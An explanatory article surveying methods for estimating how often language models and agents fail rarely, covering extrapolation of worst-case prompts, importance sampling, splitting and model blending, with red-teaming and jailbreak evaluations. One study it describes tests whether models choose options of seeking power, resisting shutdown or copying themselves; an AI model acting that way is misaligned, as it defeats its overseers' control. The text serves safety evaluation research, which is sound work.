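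The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 1.5. The paper gives the plain, non-logarithmic error as 0.17 in its main text and 0.12 in an appendix. Too many prompts had no failures for the log-normal method to give a result, so the paper compared the forecast with the naive guess that deployment would be no worse than the worst test prompt. That guess was off by a factor of about three. Most usefully, when every test prompt stayed below 50% and some deployment prompt went above it, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

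These errors are far smaller than those for fixed sentences, but the task was also easier. The deployments held at most 10,000 prompts, and the experiment could not register probabilities below 1%, or 0.2% where the researchers took 500 answers. The highest probabilities therefore had far less room to rise than the tiny ones for fixed sentences. Counting a word is also a crude way to judge an answer, since a refusal that names the ingredient would count as a failure.

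### Misaligned answers and a red-teaming budget

The same forecast also applies to users who mean no harm. Companies that build on a language model usually give it a system prompt, standing instructions that set its role and tone. Some system prompts may make the model more likely to act badly, and nobody can test every one that companies will write. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 of them, varying the line of business, the tone and the level of detail. They then asked the model 107 multiple-choice questions under these prompts. Each question had one acceptable action and one in which the model sought power, resisted being switched off or copied itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked the bad option.

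Averaged over all questions, the Gumbel-tail method's forecast of the worst system prompt was off by 0.05 in plain probability, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. These averages understate the error on the questions that need a forecast, which are those where the test had not already found a system prompt that made the bad option more likely than not. On those questions, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. When the researchers scored system prompts on groups of ten questions instead of one, the two methods did about equally well. The Gumbel-tail method was again much better at forecasting how many system prompts would tip the model towards the bad option, with an average error of about one order of magnitude against four.

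Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may be weak evidence of what it does when it is free to act. The purchasing agent might choose "ask the manager" every time in a questionnaire and still place the order without asking.

They also tried the forecasts on a practical decision in red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A red team with a fixed budget can have a cheap model write many attack prompts or an expensive model write fewer, better ones. The experiment compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they treated as costing 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. They used a small sample of each model's attacks to forecast how risky its riskiest prompt would be, then chose the model with the higher forecast.

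Across 223 combinations of budget and price, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. The forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. A comparison can still be correct if both forecasts are too high by similar amounts, so this bias matters less for choosing between models than for estimating a model's risk.

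An alternative to forecasting is red-teaming, which searches directly for prompts that cause a failure. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in use and can miss failures caused by prompts it didn't cover. Red-teaming produces examples of failures but doesn't estimate how often they will occur.

### How far the evidence reaches

Jones and colleagues checked deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than their tests, because checking a larger one would have required measuring millions of prompts. They argue that going further takes only a little more extrapolation on the same line. That argument holds only if the line stays straight beyond the tested range, where nobody has measured it. A full audit of 10,000 tasks would put the purchasing agent's year of deployment at the edge of that range, but the example reruns only 1,000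 tasks, which puts the year a factor of ten outside it.

Their test and deployment prompts also came from the same generator with the same instructions, but real deployments change as users find new purposes and attackers adjust to the model. The researchers suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, and continuing to forecast once the system is live. The purchasing agent's owner could rerun a sample of each month's tasks, refit the line, and estimate how much longer the agent can run before the risk becomes unacceptable. A new kind of invoice would enter the forecast within a month of becoming common, though the sample could still miss a rare one.

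The method gives a single estimate with no margin of error, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. All the models they tested date from 2024, so their results are not direct evidence about the agents of 2026, which take many steps and can fail at any of them.

Later work has so far tested parts of the method. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, object to the fixed sentences and use a separate model to judge whether each sampled answer is harmful. They took 309 harmful requests, had another model reword each one 25 times, and estimated an elicitation probability for all 7,725 versions. They then used 30% of the versions to predict the worst of the rest, with the formula

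P(worst of n exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

where F(τ) is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of τ or less. Their predictions matched the held-out prompts well at a range of thresholds. This is good evidence that probabilities based on judged answers can support such predictions, but it hardly tests extrapolation. They read F straight off the test set, so for any threshold above the riskiest test prompt the formula gives zero, however large the deployment. Theirs was only 2.3 times larger than the test, and a random split puts versions of almost every request on both sides.

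Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can shift a request's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. The purchasing agent's 1,000 tasks could therefore have a different tail if they were written in the auditors' tidy style than if staff typed them.

They suggest feeding their estimates into the Gumbel-tail forecast. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests the same for its own method, but that method suits the forecast less well. It measures how often random inputs make a particular word the model's top choice. Because the answer involves no randomness, each prompt's elicitation probability is either 0 or 1, so there is no tail of small values to extend.

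In the hardest test so far, the forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each message by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They did not repeat the original experiment, which is closed-source and would have meant releasing prompts about hazardous materials. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the deployment had only 2,050 prompts against 250 in the test. Jones and colleagues had found that forecasts tended to be too high for prompts that one model wrote to a single set of instructions. The WildChat messages came from thousands of people, so they are more varied and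 closer to what a deployed system receives.

No developer has yet described a release that depended on such a forecast. Anthropic's summary presents the method as something developers could use before a launch. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues count failures in simulated conversations instead of extrapolating.

The number of runs needed may be one obstacle. In the purchasing agent's example, the auditors had to recognise an elicitation probability of 0.0001. Seeing about ten failures at that rate would take 100,000 runs of a task, and the auditors do not know in advance which tasks are risky. Running all 1,000 tasks that often would take 100 million runs, ten times the agent's yearly workload. Jones and colleagues propose stopping early on prompts that look safe, since only the top ten affect the line, but those ten would still need a million runs.

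## How is a very small failure probability measured for a single prompt?

The simplest way to measure a prompt's elicitation probability is to run the prompt many times and count the failures. If the true probability is p and the auditors run the prompt n times, they can expect np failures, and the relative error of their estimate is about

1/√(np)

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures observed. If a prompt fails with probability 1 in 10,000, running it 100,000 times produces about ten failures, which gives a relative error of 32%. The 95% range for the true rate then stretches from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. Cutting the error to 10% takes 100 failures, or a million runs. At a probability of one in a million, the same precision takes 100 million runs.

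### What a single answer hides

Many safety tests collect only one answer to each prompt. To measure how much this misses, Angell and colleagues gave five open models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, 313 such requests from a public test set called StrongREJECT, with no jailbreaks added. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at random.

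| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at up to about 1,000 samples per request, and to more requests beyond that.

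Some of the increase could come from errors by the judge, a language model that scored every answer. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" answer in 10,000 even if the tested model never failed. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that the judge is more accurate than that. If false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. It might do worse on other models' answers, and any test of very rare failures needs a judge that makes errors less often than the tested model fails.

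### How risk grows over repeated runs

A prompt with elicitation probability p fails at least once in k runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. While k is much smaller than 1/p, this is roughly kp, so ten times as many runs bring ten times the risk. When prompts differ in probability, the share of them that should fail at least once is an average over all of them:

share(k) = 1 − average of (1 − p)^k

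Two sets of prompts can give the same results on the first run but different results on later runs. For example, every prompt in one set might have a 9% chance of failing, while the other set also averages 9% but its probabilities vary widely, and half are below one in 1,000.

| Runs of each prompt | Share that has failed, all prompts at 9% | Share that has failed, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
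| 10 | 61% | 25% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 62% |

In the mixed set, the share of prompts that have not yet failed drops from 60% after 100 runs to 48% after 1,000 and 38% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in runs multiplies this share by about 0.79, so the curve is a power law. This happens whenever the share of prompts with a failure probability below p is proportional to p^b for small p, for some fixed b (0.1 in this example). After k runs, the prompts that have not failed are mostly those with failure probabilities below about 1/k, so their share is proportional to k^(−b). Any single prompt's chance of getting through k runs without failing still falls exponentially with k, and the power law comes entirely from mixing prompts with different failure probabilities.

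The power law can stop holding without warning. If some prompts can never fail, the curve levels off below 100%. If every prompt has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run, nearly all of them will have failed after several thousand runs. An auditor who extends a power law from 100 runs to a million is assuming something about prompts that very rarely fail, and 100 runs provide almost no information about those prompts.

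### Importance sampling

If auditors have a second model that fails often, importance sampling lets them estimate the probability with far fewer samples than counting failures directly. They sample from the second model, then correct for how much less often the real model would produce the same failures.

Let P(x) be the probability that the real model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the failure-prone model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is the sum of P(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

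p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the failure-prone model, in which each failure counts for its weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). With k samples, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/k) × Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ)

Suppose the auditors have a version of the purchasing agent that overspends often, and they run it 500 times on one awkward request. It overspends in 100 of the runs, and the average weight of those runs is 0.0005. The estimated probability that the real agent overspends on this request is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 runs of the real agent would have had a 95% chance of showing no overspending.

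The precision depends on how evenly the weight is spread across the failures. If all 100 failures had the same weight, the relative error would be about 9%. If one failure carried half of the total weight, removing it would halve the estimate, and the relative error would be about 50%. Analysts measure how evenly the weight is spread with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is about four in the second case.

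The best possible Q would produce only failures, in the same relative proportions as the real model. Every weight would then equal p, and a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this Q without already knowing p, so the practical aim is a Q that fails often and in the same ways as the real model.

The formula gives the right answer on average as long as Q can produce every failure that P can, but almost every individual test can still be wrong. Suppose the real agent fails in 1 of 10,000 runs, half the time by plain overspending and half by splitting an order. Suppose also that the failure-prone version often overspends but splits an order only once in 100,000 runs. In 99.5% of tests with 500 runs, no split order appears and the estimate is about half the true value. In nearly all the rest, one appears with a weight of 5, and the estimate jumps to about 1%, about 100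 times the true value.

Long tasks are also harder because a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. If each of 50 steps multiplied the weight by either 1.25 or 0.8, the weights of whole runs would typically differ from the middle value by a factor of about five. Angell and colleagues give formulas for conversations with several turns, but they tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

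### How much importance sampling saves

Angell and colleagues compared importance sampling with plain counting on the same five models. Their estimates matched counts from 10,000 samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also tested two models on questions that invite flattery or invented facts, such as one about the mating habits of a nonexistent octopus. In those tests, importance sampling saved more samples for the rarer behaviour.

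Angell and colleagues could check only part of this. In 10,000 samples, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about ten failures, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about one. They say that 500 samples are enough for rates around 1 in 10,000, but their reference counts are very rough at that level. They also excluded requests with a count of zero from the comparison. Some of their estimates are far below 1 in 10,000, down to about five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and no count could confirm or refute a rate that low.

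Because their estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could measure the effect of rewording in detail. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest of 25 rewordings, a factor of about 200,000. Plain sampling confirmed the general pattern. When they sampled 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in their riskiest rewording.

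Their forecast of the riskiest unseen prompt also depended on these estimates. With only one answer per prompt, every estimated probability would have been 0 or 1, so they could not have distinguished a prompt that fails once in 1,000 runs from one that never fails.

### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling requires a second model and the probability of each answer under both models. Multilevel splitting uses only the original model and a score for closeness to failure, and it breaks a rare failure into a series of steps, each common enough to measure.

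Suppose the auditors run one request 1,000 times and score how close each run came to a violation. They keep the best-scoring 100 runs and set the first level at the lowest score among them, so the chance of reaching that level is about 0.1. They then make new runs from those 100, for example by restarting each one partway through, and keep only new runs that also reach the first level. When they have 1,000 again, they set a second level in the same way. If it takes five steps of 0.1 to reach a violation, the probability is

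0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000

With 5,000 runs in total, each of the five steps has a relative error of about 9.5%, and the final estimate has a relative error of about 21%. Plain counting would need about 2.2 million runs to reach the same error. The real reduction in runs is smaller, because runs that share an ancestor resemble one another and the auditors have to discard many attempts. An error that affects every step also compounds, so if each step's probability is 20% too high, the final estimate is about 2.5 times the true value.

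Splitting keeps producing runs until some of them cross the violation line, so it does not extend a curve beyond the data as an extreme-value model does. It still relies on the closeness score. If a failure comes without a near-miss, as when the purchasing agent misreads a foreign currency, the first level would discard most of the runs heading for it, and the estimate would usually omit that failure.

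*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-made score with one learned from a model's internal representations. When estimating how often a model misreads handwritten digits, where plain sampling gives the true rate, its error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of ordinary splitting with a hand-made score. For jailbreaks of language models, the paper reports an average error of 2.6%. But the reference values had an average uncertainty of about 28% in either direction, so that test is too imprecise to confirm an accuracy close to 2.6%.

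### Splitting an answer while the model writes it

A language model writes an answer one piece at a time, so auditors can apply a similar idea to unfinished answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method physicists devised to simulate protein binding.

Suppose the auditors start 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and pause them all after 20 words. Ten look as if they might turn harmful. The auditors replace those ten with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. They cut the other 990 to 500, which share the remaining 0.99. The model then continues all 1,000, and the auditors repeat the sorting at later pauses. If 25 copies that still have a weight of 0.00002 end in failure and no other answers do, the estimate is 25 × 0.00002, or one in 2,000.

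Copying and thinning leave the total weight of each group unchanged, so the estimate is correct on average however the auditors group the answers. Good grouping only makes it more precise. Liu and colleagues found that a harmfulness score gives little information about the first few words of an answer, so they grouped early drafts by the model's internal representations and switched to the harmfulness score later.

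The method was tested on a small model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it gives a toxic continuation of one prompt. Out of about a million plain samples, 13 were toxic, a rate of about 1.2 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, the best versions of the method gave an average over 40 runs that almost matched this rate. Plain sampling with that many samples would find no toxic continuations about 84% of the time. Single runs were still unreliable, since the estimates varied from run to run by more than their own average. The method improved on plain sampling by about a factor of two.

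Their tests on Llama-3.1-8B used 1,024 samples per request, and their method came closer to the reference count than that of Angell and colleagues in all three kinds of request reported in detail. Harmful answers were not rare in two of these, occurring 2.6% and 3.8% of the time. At the lower rate, plain counting would find about 27 failures, which gives a relative error of about 19%. The third kind, about illegal goods, had a rate of 0.25%, and the new method was off by 26%, compared with 129% for the older one.

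Weighted ensemble sampling also gives more accurate estimates when auditors change the definition of failure after sampling. Liu and colleagues ran both methods with a strict definition of toxicity, then reused the samples with a looser one, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. The method of Angell and colleagues estimated the new rate at 12 in 100,000, because its failure-prone model had concentrated on answers that met the strict definition. The weighted ensemble, with the best grouping, estimated it at 28.5.

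### Models reachable only through an interface

Outside auditors can often prompt a model and read its answers but cannot see its internal workings or word probabilities. Weighted ensemble sampling still works if they use only the harmfulness score for grouping, but it is less precise. On the requests about illegal goods, the error rose from 26% to 61%.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a different method that needs only finished answers. It starts with a complete answer, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the new answer scores closer to the rare behaviour, it replaces the old one. If it scores further away, it replaces the old one only some of the time. After many rounds, the method visits each answer x with a probability proportional to

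P(x) × e^(λs(x))

where s(x) is the score and λ sets how strongly the method favours high scores. The auditors chose that bias, so they can divide it out afterwards, once they have combined runs with several values of λ to find the right overall scale.

Dorman and colleagues tested this on another small model trained on children's stories. They estimated how often the model would write something very hard to read in response to one fixed prompt. Using as many generated words as 4.2 million plain samples, their method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the estimates for the rarest outputs by nearly 100%, so those are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Many of the extreme answers scored as hard to read because the model repeated a syllable endlessly, which the readability formula counted as one very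 long word.

Both methods restart an answer in the middle, which requires an interface that lets users supply the beginning of the model's reply. For the purchasing agent, restarting would also require restoring the order form, the inbox and everything else the agent had touched. That is practical in a simulation but not in the company's live systems.

Eshra and colleagues avoid restarts by varying the prompt. They generate prompts of 40 word fragments from a set of random numbers, then use splitting to find prompts that make a model run on too long. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they began with 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses, all above 878 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They altered the random numbers behind those prompts to make 900 more whose responses also exceeded 878 tokens. They repeated this at 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About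 a third of the final set produced responses over 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.4 in 10,000, from 3,700 prompts. GPT-5.4 passed the same limit on 1.3% of the prompts.

These figures are averages over artificial prompts, so they don't show how likely failure is for any one prompt. Eshra and colleagues checked their method against plain counting for four combinations of model and behaviour and found good agreement, but they don't claim it is accurate at much lower probabilities.

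### When the prompt is random and the answer is fixed

If a model always chooses its most likely next word, the same prompt always gives the same answer, so only the prompts vary. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods for this case on three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or jumbled English words. The goal was to estimate how often a random input would make a particular word the model's top choice. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find words with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then had only 65,536 runs to recover those rates.

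Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that favour the chosen word. One adjusted each position in the input separately, and the other moved step by step through whole inputs. Because such a search fails if it never finds an input that produces the word, Wu and Hilton also tried methods that work on the model's internal state just before it picks a word. The more successful one splits each recorded state into two parts, pairs every first part with every second part, and counts how many of the combinations would produce the word. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to detect a rate of one in a billion. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, and the estimate is biased if they don't.

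Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than the internal-state methods, and that both did better than plain sampling. They were still interested in internal-state methods because a method that has to find a failing input first is no better than the red-teaming it might replace.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu, applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal states. Each state's closeness score is the gap between the chosen word's score and the best competing word's score. The method starts with 2,000 states, then repeatedly keeps those with the highest closeness scores and varies them at random without letting their closeness scores fall below the level already reached.

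The method draws those variations from a probability distribution fitted to real states, and the estimate depends heavily on the tail of that distribution. On the hexadecimal text, Parulekar and Liu tried the method on 12 words. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. That share fell to 8% with the heavier-tailed distribution they chose as standard, and to zero with a still heavier one. Splitting therefore still requires a guess about the shape of a tail here, but for the model's internal states instead of the failures. There are more data on internal states, but an extreme state may not correspond to any real input.

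### Scoring the estimates

To compare such methods, researchers need a penalty for wrong estimates that treats a tenfold error alike at one in 100,000 and at one in a billion. Wu and Hilton used

penalty = r/e − ln(r/e) − 1

where r is the true rate and e is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinity, and the search methods often return zero because they find no input that works. Wu and Hilton handled this by passing every method's estimates through a fitted formula that turned zeros into small positive numbers. They chose the formula's constants by comparing the estimates with the true rates. Auditors of a real system do not know the true rates, so they could not make that correction.

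Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite at zero:

penalty = r^(α−2) × ∫ (t − r)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = r to t = e

The integral adds up the error between the true rate and the estimate, weighting each part more heavily the closer it is to zero. The tiny number ε keeps the total finite when e is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. With α = 2 and no ε, the formula is the same as Wu and Hilton's.

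| α | Cost of an estimate ten times too low | Cost of an estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.4 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for a neutral comparison of methods and 3 to 6 for an audit of catastrophic risks.

The choice of α can reverse the ranking of two estimation methods. Suppose one method gives the purchasing agent's auditors estimates that are five times too high half of the time and five times too low the other half, while another is always ten times too high. At α = 1.5, the first has an average loss of 1.4 and the second 3.0. At α = 2, the first has an average loss of 1.6 and the second 1.4, so the second ranks higher even though its estimates are always further from the truth.

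Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal when they reran Wu and Hilton's test. They fixed an error in the code for the pairing method and left out the correction that used the true rates. These are the average penalties for the four-layer model.

| Method | Penalty at α = 1.5 | Penalty at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input search, whole inputs | 380 | 279,000 |
| Input search, one position at a time | 707 | 538,000 |
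| Pairing parts of internal states | 47 | 857 |
| Splitting on internal states | 28 | 4,547 |

The input searches that did best in the original test now came last, mostly because of their estimates of zero. Of the other two methods, splitting was more accurate overall but sometimes gave estimates that were far too low. The pairing method usually estimated too high, which is penalized only lightly when α is 2. It was also 300 to 400 times faster.

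The advantage of splitting at α = 1.5 is less certain than it looks in the table. A word with a true rate of one in a billion appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, so its measured rate could easily be off by half. When Parulekar and Liu removed the words with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat the pairing method in every model.

A method that tends to overestimate failure probabilities is a reasonable choice for auditors deciding whether the purchasing agent is safe enough to release. But the pairing method could mislead them about which of 1,000 requests to fix first, because it overstates the rarest failures most, which would make them look closer to the common ones than they are.

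## Can a less safe version of a model show how often the safer one fails?

Importance sampling needs a model that fails often. Developers usually have one because they save copies of a model during training, and a copy saved before safety training ends will normally fail more often than the finished model. Developers can also use such a copy without reweighting anything, through a method called logit-path extrapolation. They blend the two models in several proportions, count the failures of the blends that fail often, and extend the trend to the safer model. The method is named after logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next word.

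### Extending the trend

To choose each word, a blend takes a weighted average of the two models' scores for every candidate word and turns the averages into probabilities. The blend's number is the safer model's share of the weight, so 0 is the less safe model, 0.6 gives the safer model's scores 60% of the weight, and 1 is the safer model.

Suppose the purchasing agent's developer still has an earlier version that overspends more often. The auditors run one awkward request 1,000 times on each of three blends of the two versions.

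| Blend | Failure rate | Failures in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10^(−1), or 10% | 100 |
| 0.7 | 10^(−1.5), or 3.2% | 32 |
| 0.8 | 10^(−2), or 1% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10^(−2.5), or 0.32% (forecast) | not run |
| 1.0, the real agent | 10^(−3), or 0.1% (forecast) | not run |

The exponent falls by 0.5 with every step of 0.1, so two more steps take the rate to one in 1,000.

In this case the blends save no runs. The auditors used 3,000 runs, and 3,000 runs of the real agent would have shown about three violations, which gives an estimate about as precise as the fitted line. Blends save runs when failures are rarer. If the same three rates had come from blends of 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7, the line would predict a violation rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of a factor of about three. The auditors would need about 90,000 runs of the real agent to estimate that rate as precisely by counting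 violations.

### A test on 200 harmful requests

The method's developers tested it in May 2026 on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version of it that seldom refuses. They sampled 100,000 answers from Qwen 3 4B to each of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, to learn how often it really complied.

The forecasting method first samples ten answers per blend, starting near the safer model and moving away from it until at least half the answers comply. It then works back toward the safer model with up to 100 answers per blend, stops when a blend produces no compliant answer, and fits a line to the logarithms of the compliance rates.

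The test used only requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. It answered some of these at least once in 100,000 tries and others never. The forecasts separated the two groups as well as plain counting did, using up to 30 times fewer sampled responses. They also beat the simplest form of importance sampling, which drew samples directly from the less safe model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to bring their failure-prone model closer to the real one.

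This score measures how well the forecasts rank requests, not how accurately they estimate rates. It is the chance that a request from the first group gets a higher forecast than a request from the second, so it would be the same if every forecast were 100 times too high. A developer could use such a ranking to decide which requests to fix first, but the purchasing agent's managers could not use it to estimate the number of violations. The split between the groups is also imprecise, since a request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing no compliant answer in 100,000 tries.

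### Failures that the two models do not share

A commenter on the results objected that the two models may fail in different ways, and gave the example of a developer estimating how often a model insults its users. The less safe version often uses the word "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". The safer model uses "numbskull" once in a million answers and "buffoon" once in 100,000. As the blend moves towards the less safe model, "numbskull" becomes common and "buffoon" does not. The developer therefore counts only "numbskull" insults and extrapolates to a rate of one in a million, but the safer model's true rate is 11 in a million.

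Running the same blends more times would not reveal the mistake, because the measured points could lie exactly on the line. The rate departs from the line only near the safer model, where failures are too rare to count. The purchasing agent would have this problem if its training had nearly eliminated plain overspending but done little to stop it from splitting orders into several payments.

Importance sampling has the same weakness. Angell and colleagues say the key challenge is building an unsafe model with the same harmful behaviours as the real one. Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble method avoids this problem by sampling only from the real model.

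### Reading the slope from one batch

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates the failure rates themselves. Its main example is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to write safer code for comparing two secret tokens, such as passwords. The code fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, because the time the test takes can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 runs, neither the original model nor the safer one typically fails. Counting both rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs. The paper also estimated them by fitting a line through four points on the path between the models, extended past the original to where failures are common. This took 4,096 runs and came within a factor of about 2.5 of both counts. Reichherzer and colleagues attribute part of that agreement to luck.

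Their method, ALE, needs judged answers from only one point on the path. To choose it, they sample answers along the path without judging them and measure how far the word probabilities have moved from the original model's. They use this to estimate where the failure rate is climbing steadily and where it is about to level off, then judge one batch of answers from the top of the steady climb.

One batch of answers from a blend gives the failure rate at that point, and the failures in it also give the slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the blend's failing answers. If a small step towards the safer model made every failing answer 11% less likely, the rate would fall by 11%. In practice, some failing answers drop in probability faster than others, and the rate falls by their average percentage drop, weighted by each answer's probability. More likely answers turn up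 more often in the batch, so a plain average over the sampled failures already has the right weighting.

The speed of each answer comes from the probabilities of its words. Let d(w) be the logarithm of word w's probability under the safer model minus the same logarithm under the less safe one. As the blend moves towards the safer model, the log-probability of a word in the answer changes at the rate of its own d minus the average d of all the words the blend might have chosen there. Adding this up over the words of an answer gives

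G = Σ [d(w) − average d at that step]

and the slope is the average of G over the failures in the batch. For a batch taken at blend b, the forecast for the safer model is

rate ≈ (rate at b) × exp[(1 − b) × slope]

In the purchasing agent's case, 100 of the 1,000 runs at a blend of 0.6 were violations. If their average G is −11.5, the forecast is 0.1 × exp(0.4 × −11.5), or one in 1,000, the same as the forecast from three blends. The calculation needs no extra runs, but it needs both models' probabilities for every possible next word, which outside auditors often cannot see.

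Reichherzer and colleagues estimated 41 failure rates from batches of 1,024 judged answers and compared them with direct counts. Of these estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the count, at rates down to a few in 100,000. Some counts include only five failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the measured rate to more than twice it, and the test could not have shown much closer agreement in those cases. In a separate comparison on 32 rates, the median error was a factor of 2.1 for a line through four blends and 1.35 for the single-batch slope, with the same number of judged answers.

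ALE saves more judging than computing. For the 29 rates that concerned short pieces of code, it needed 14,300 judged answers, while a tuned form of importance sampling needed 56,100. ALE also sampled about 36,000 answers that nobody judged, so the total number of runs was nearly the same. Importance sampling was slightly more accurate, with a median error of 1.19 against 1.36 for ALE. The saving in judging justifies the lower accuracy if people judge the answers, but not if a cheap program does.

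### Where the estimates missed

The other 12 rates were for complete functions from a public benchmark of secure coding. Reichherzer and colleagues compared an earlier and a later copy of a model from the same training run, and estimated how often each wrote code that worked but failed a security test. They made one estimate from the slope of each batch and another by reweighting its failures, as in importance sampling. They also measured how many of the failing programs in the direct count had appeared among the failures they sampled on the path.

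| Task and training step | Counted failures per 100,000 | Share of these seen on the path | Slope estimate | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, step 10 | 12 | 0% | 1.3 times too high | 75 times too low |
| File conversion, step 8 | 10 | 0% | 1.2 times too low | 11 times too high |
| File conversion, step 9 | 8 | 12% | 8 times too low | 24 times too low |
| Encryption, step 7 | 390 | 90% | 5 times too high | 1.3 times too high |
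| Search patterns, step 10 | 19 | 97% | 1.9 times too high | 1.1 times too high |

Reweighting works well when the path produces nearly all of the target's failures. When it doesn't, the estimate can be far too high or far too low, for the same reason importance sampling went wrong on the purchasing agent's split orders. In every case of low coverage, the slope estimate was closer to the count than the reweighted estimate was, but at step 9 of the file conversion task it was still only an eighth of the count.

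That task shows how two copies of one model can come to fail differently. The function reads a YAML file, and a malicious file can exploit a program that opens it with an unsafe loader. The training taught the model only to pick the safe loader. By steps 8 and 9, every failure in the direct counts already used the safe loader but did not handle the error that a malicious file causes. Like the "buffoons" in the example, these were failures of a kind that the training had not addressed. Failing the benchmark's test in this way doesn't show that an attacker could have done any harm, so part of the difficulty came from how the benchmark defined failure.

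In the encryption task, the line forecast the failure rate well at step 10 even though the true rate did not follow the line. At the point where Reichherzer and colleagues took their batch, 30% of answers failed. The line predicted a failure rate of 2% at step 7, where counting failures gave 0.39%, and 0.016% at step 10, where counting gave 0.012%. The true rate fell much faster than the line at first and much more slowly afterwards, and the two errors nearly cancelled. The fall probably slowed because most of the remaining failures were of other kinds, since none of the failing programs counted at step 10 had appeared on the path.

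Comparing the two estimates only sometimes reveals an error. At step 10 of the encryption task they differ by a factor of 100, so at least one is clearly wrong. At step 9 of file conversion they differ by only a factor of three, but both are far too low.

A batch with more failures can also give a worse estimate. In a separate experiment on short pieces of code, Reichherzer and colleagues moved the batch further along the path, where failures are more common. For one target, a single answer supplied 99.1% of the reweighted estimate. When they moved the batch one unit further, that answer no longer appeared and the estimate was too low by a factor of 283.

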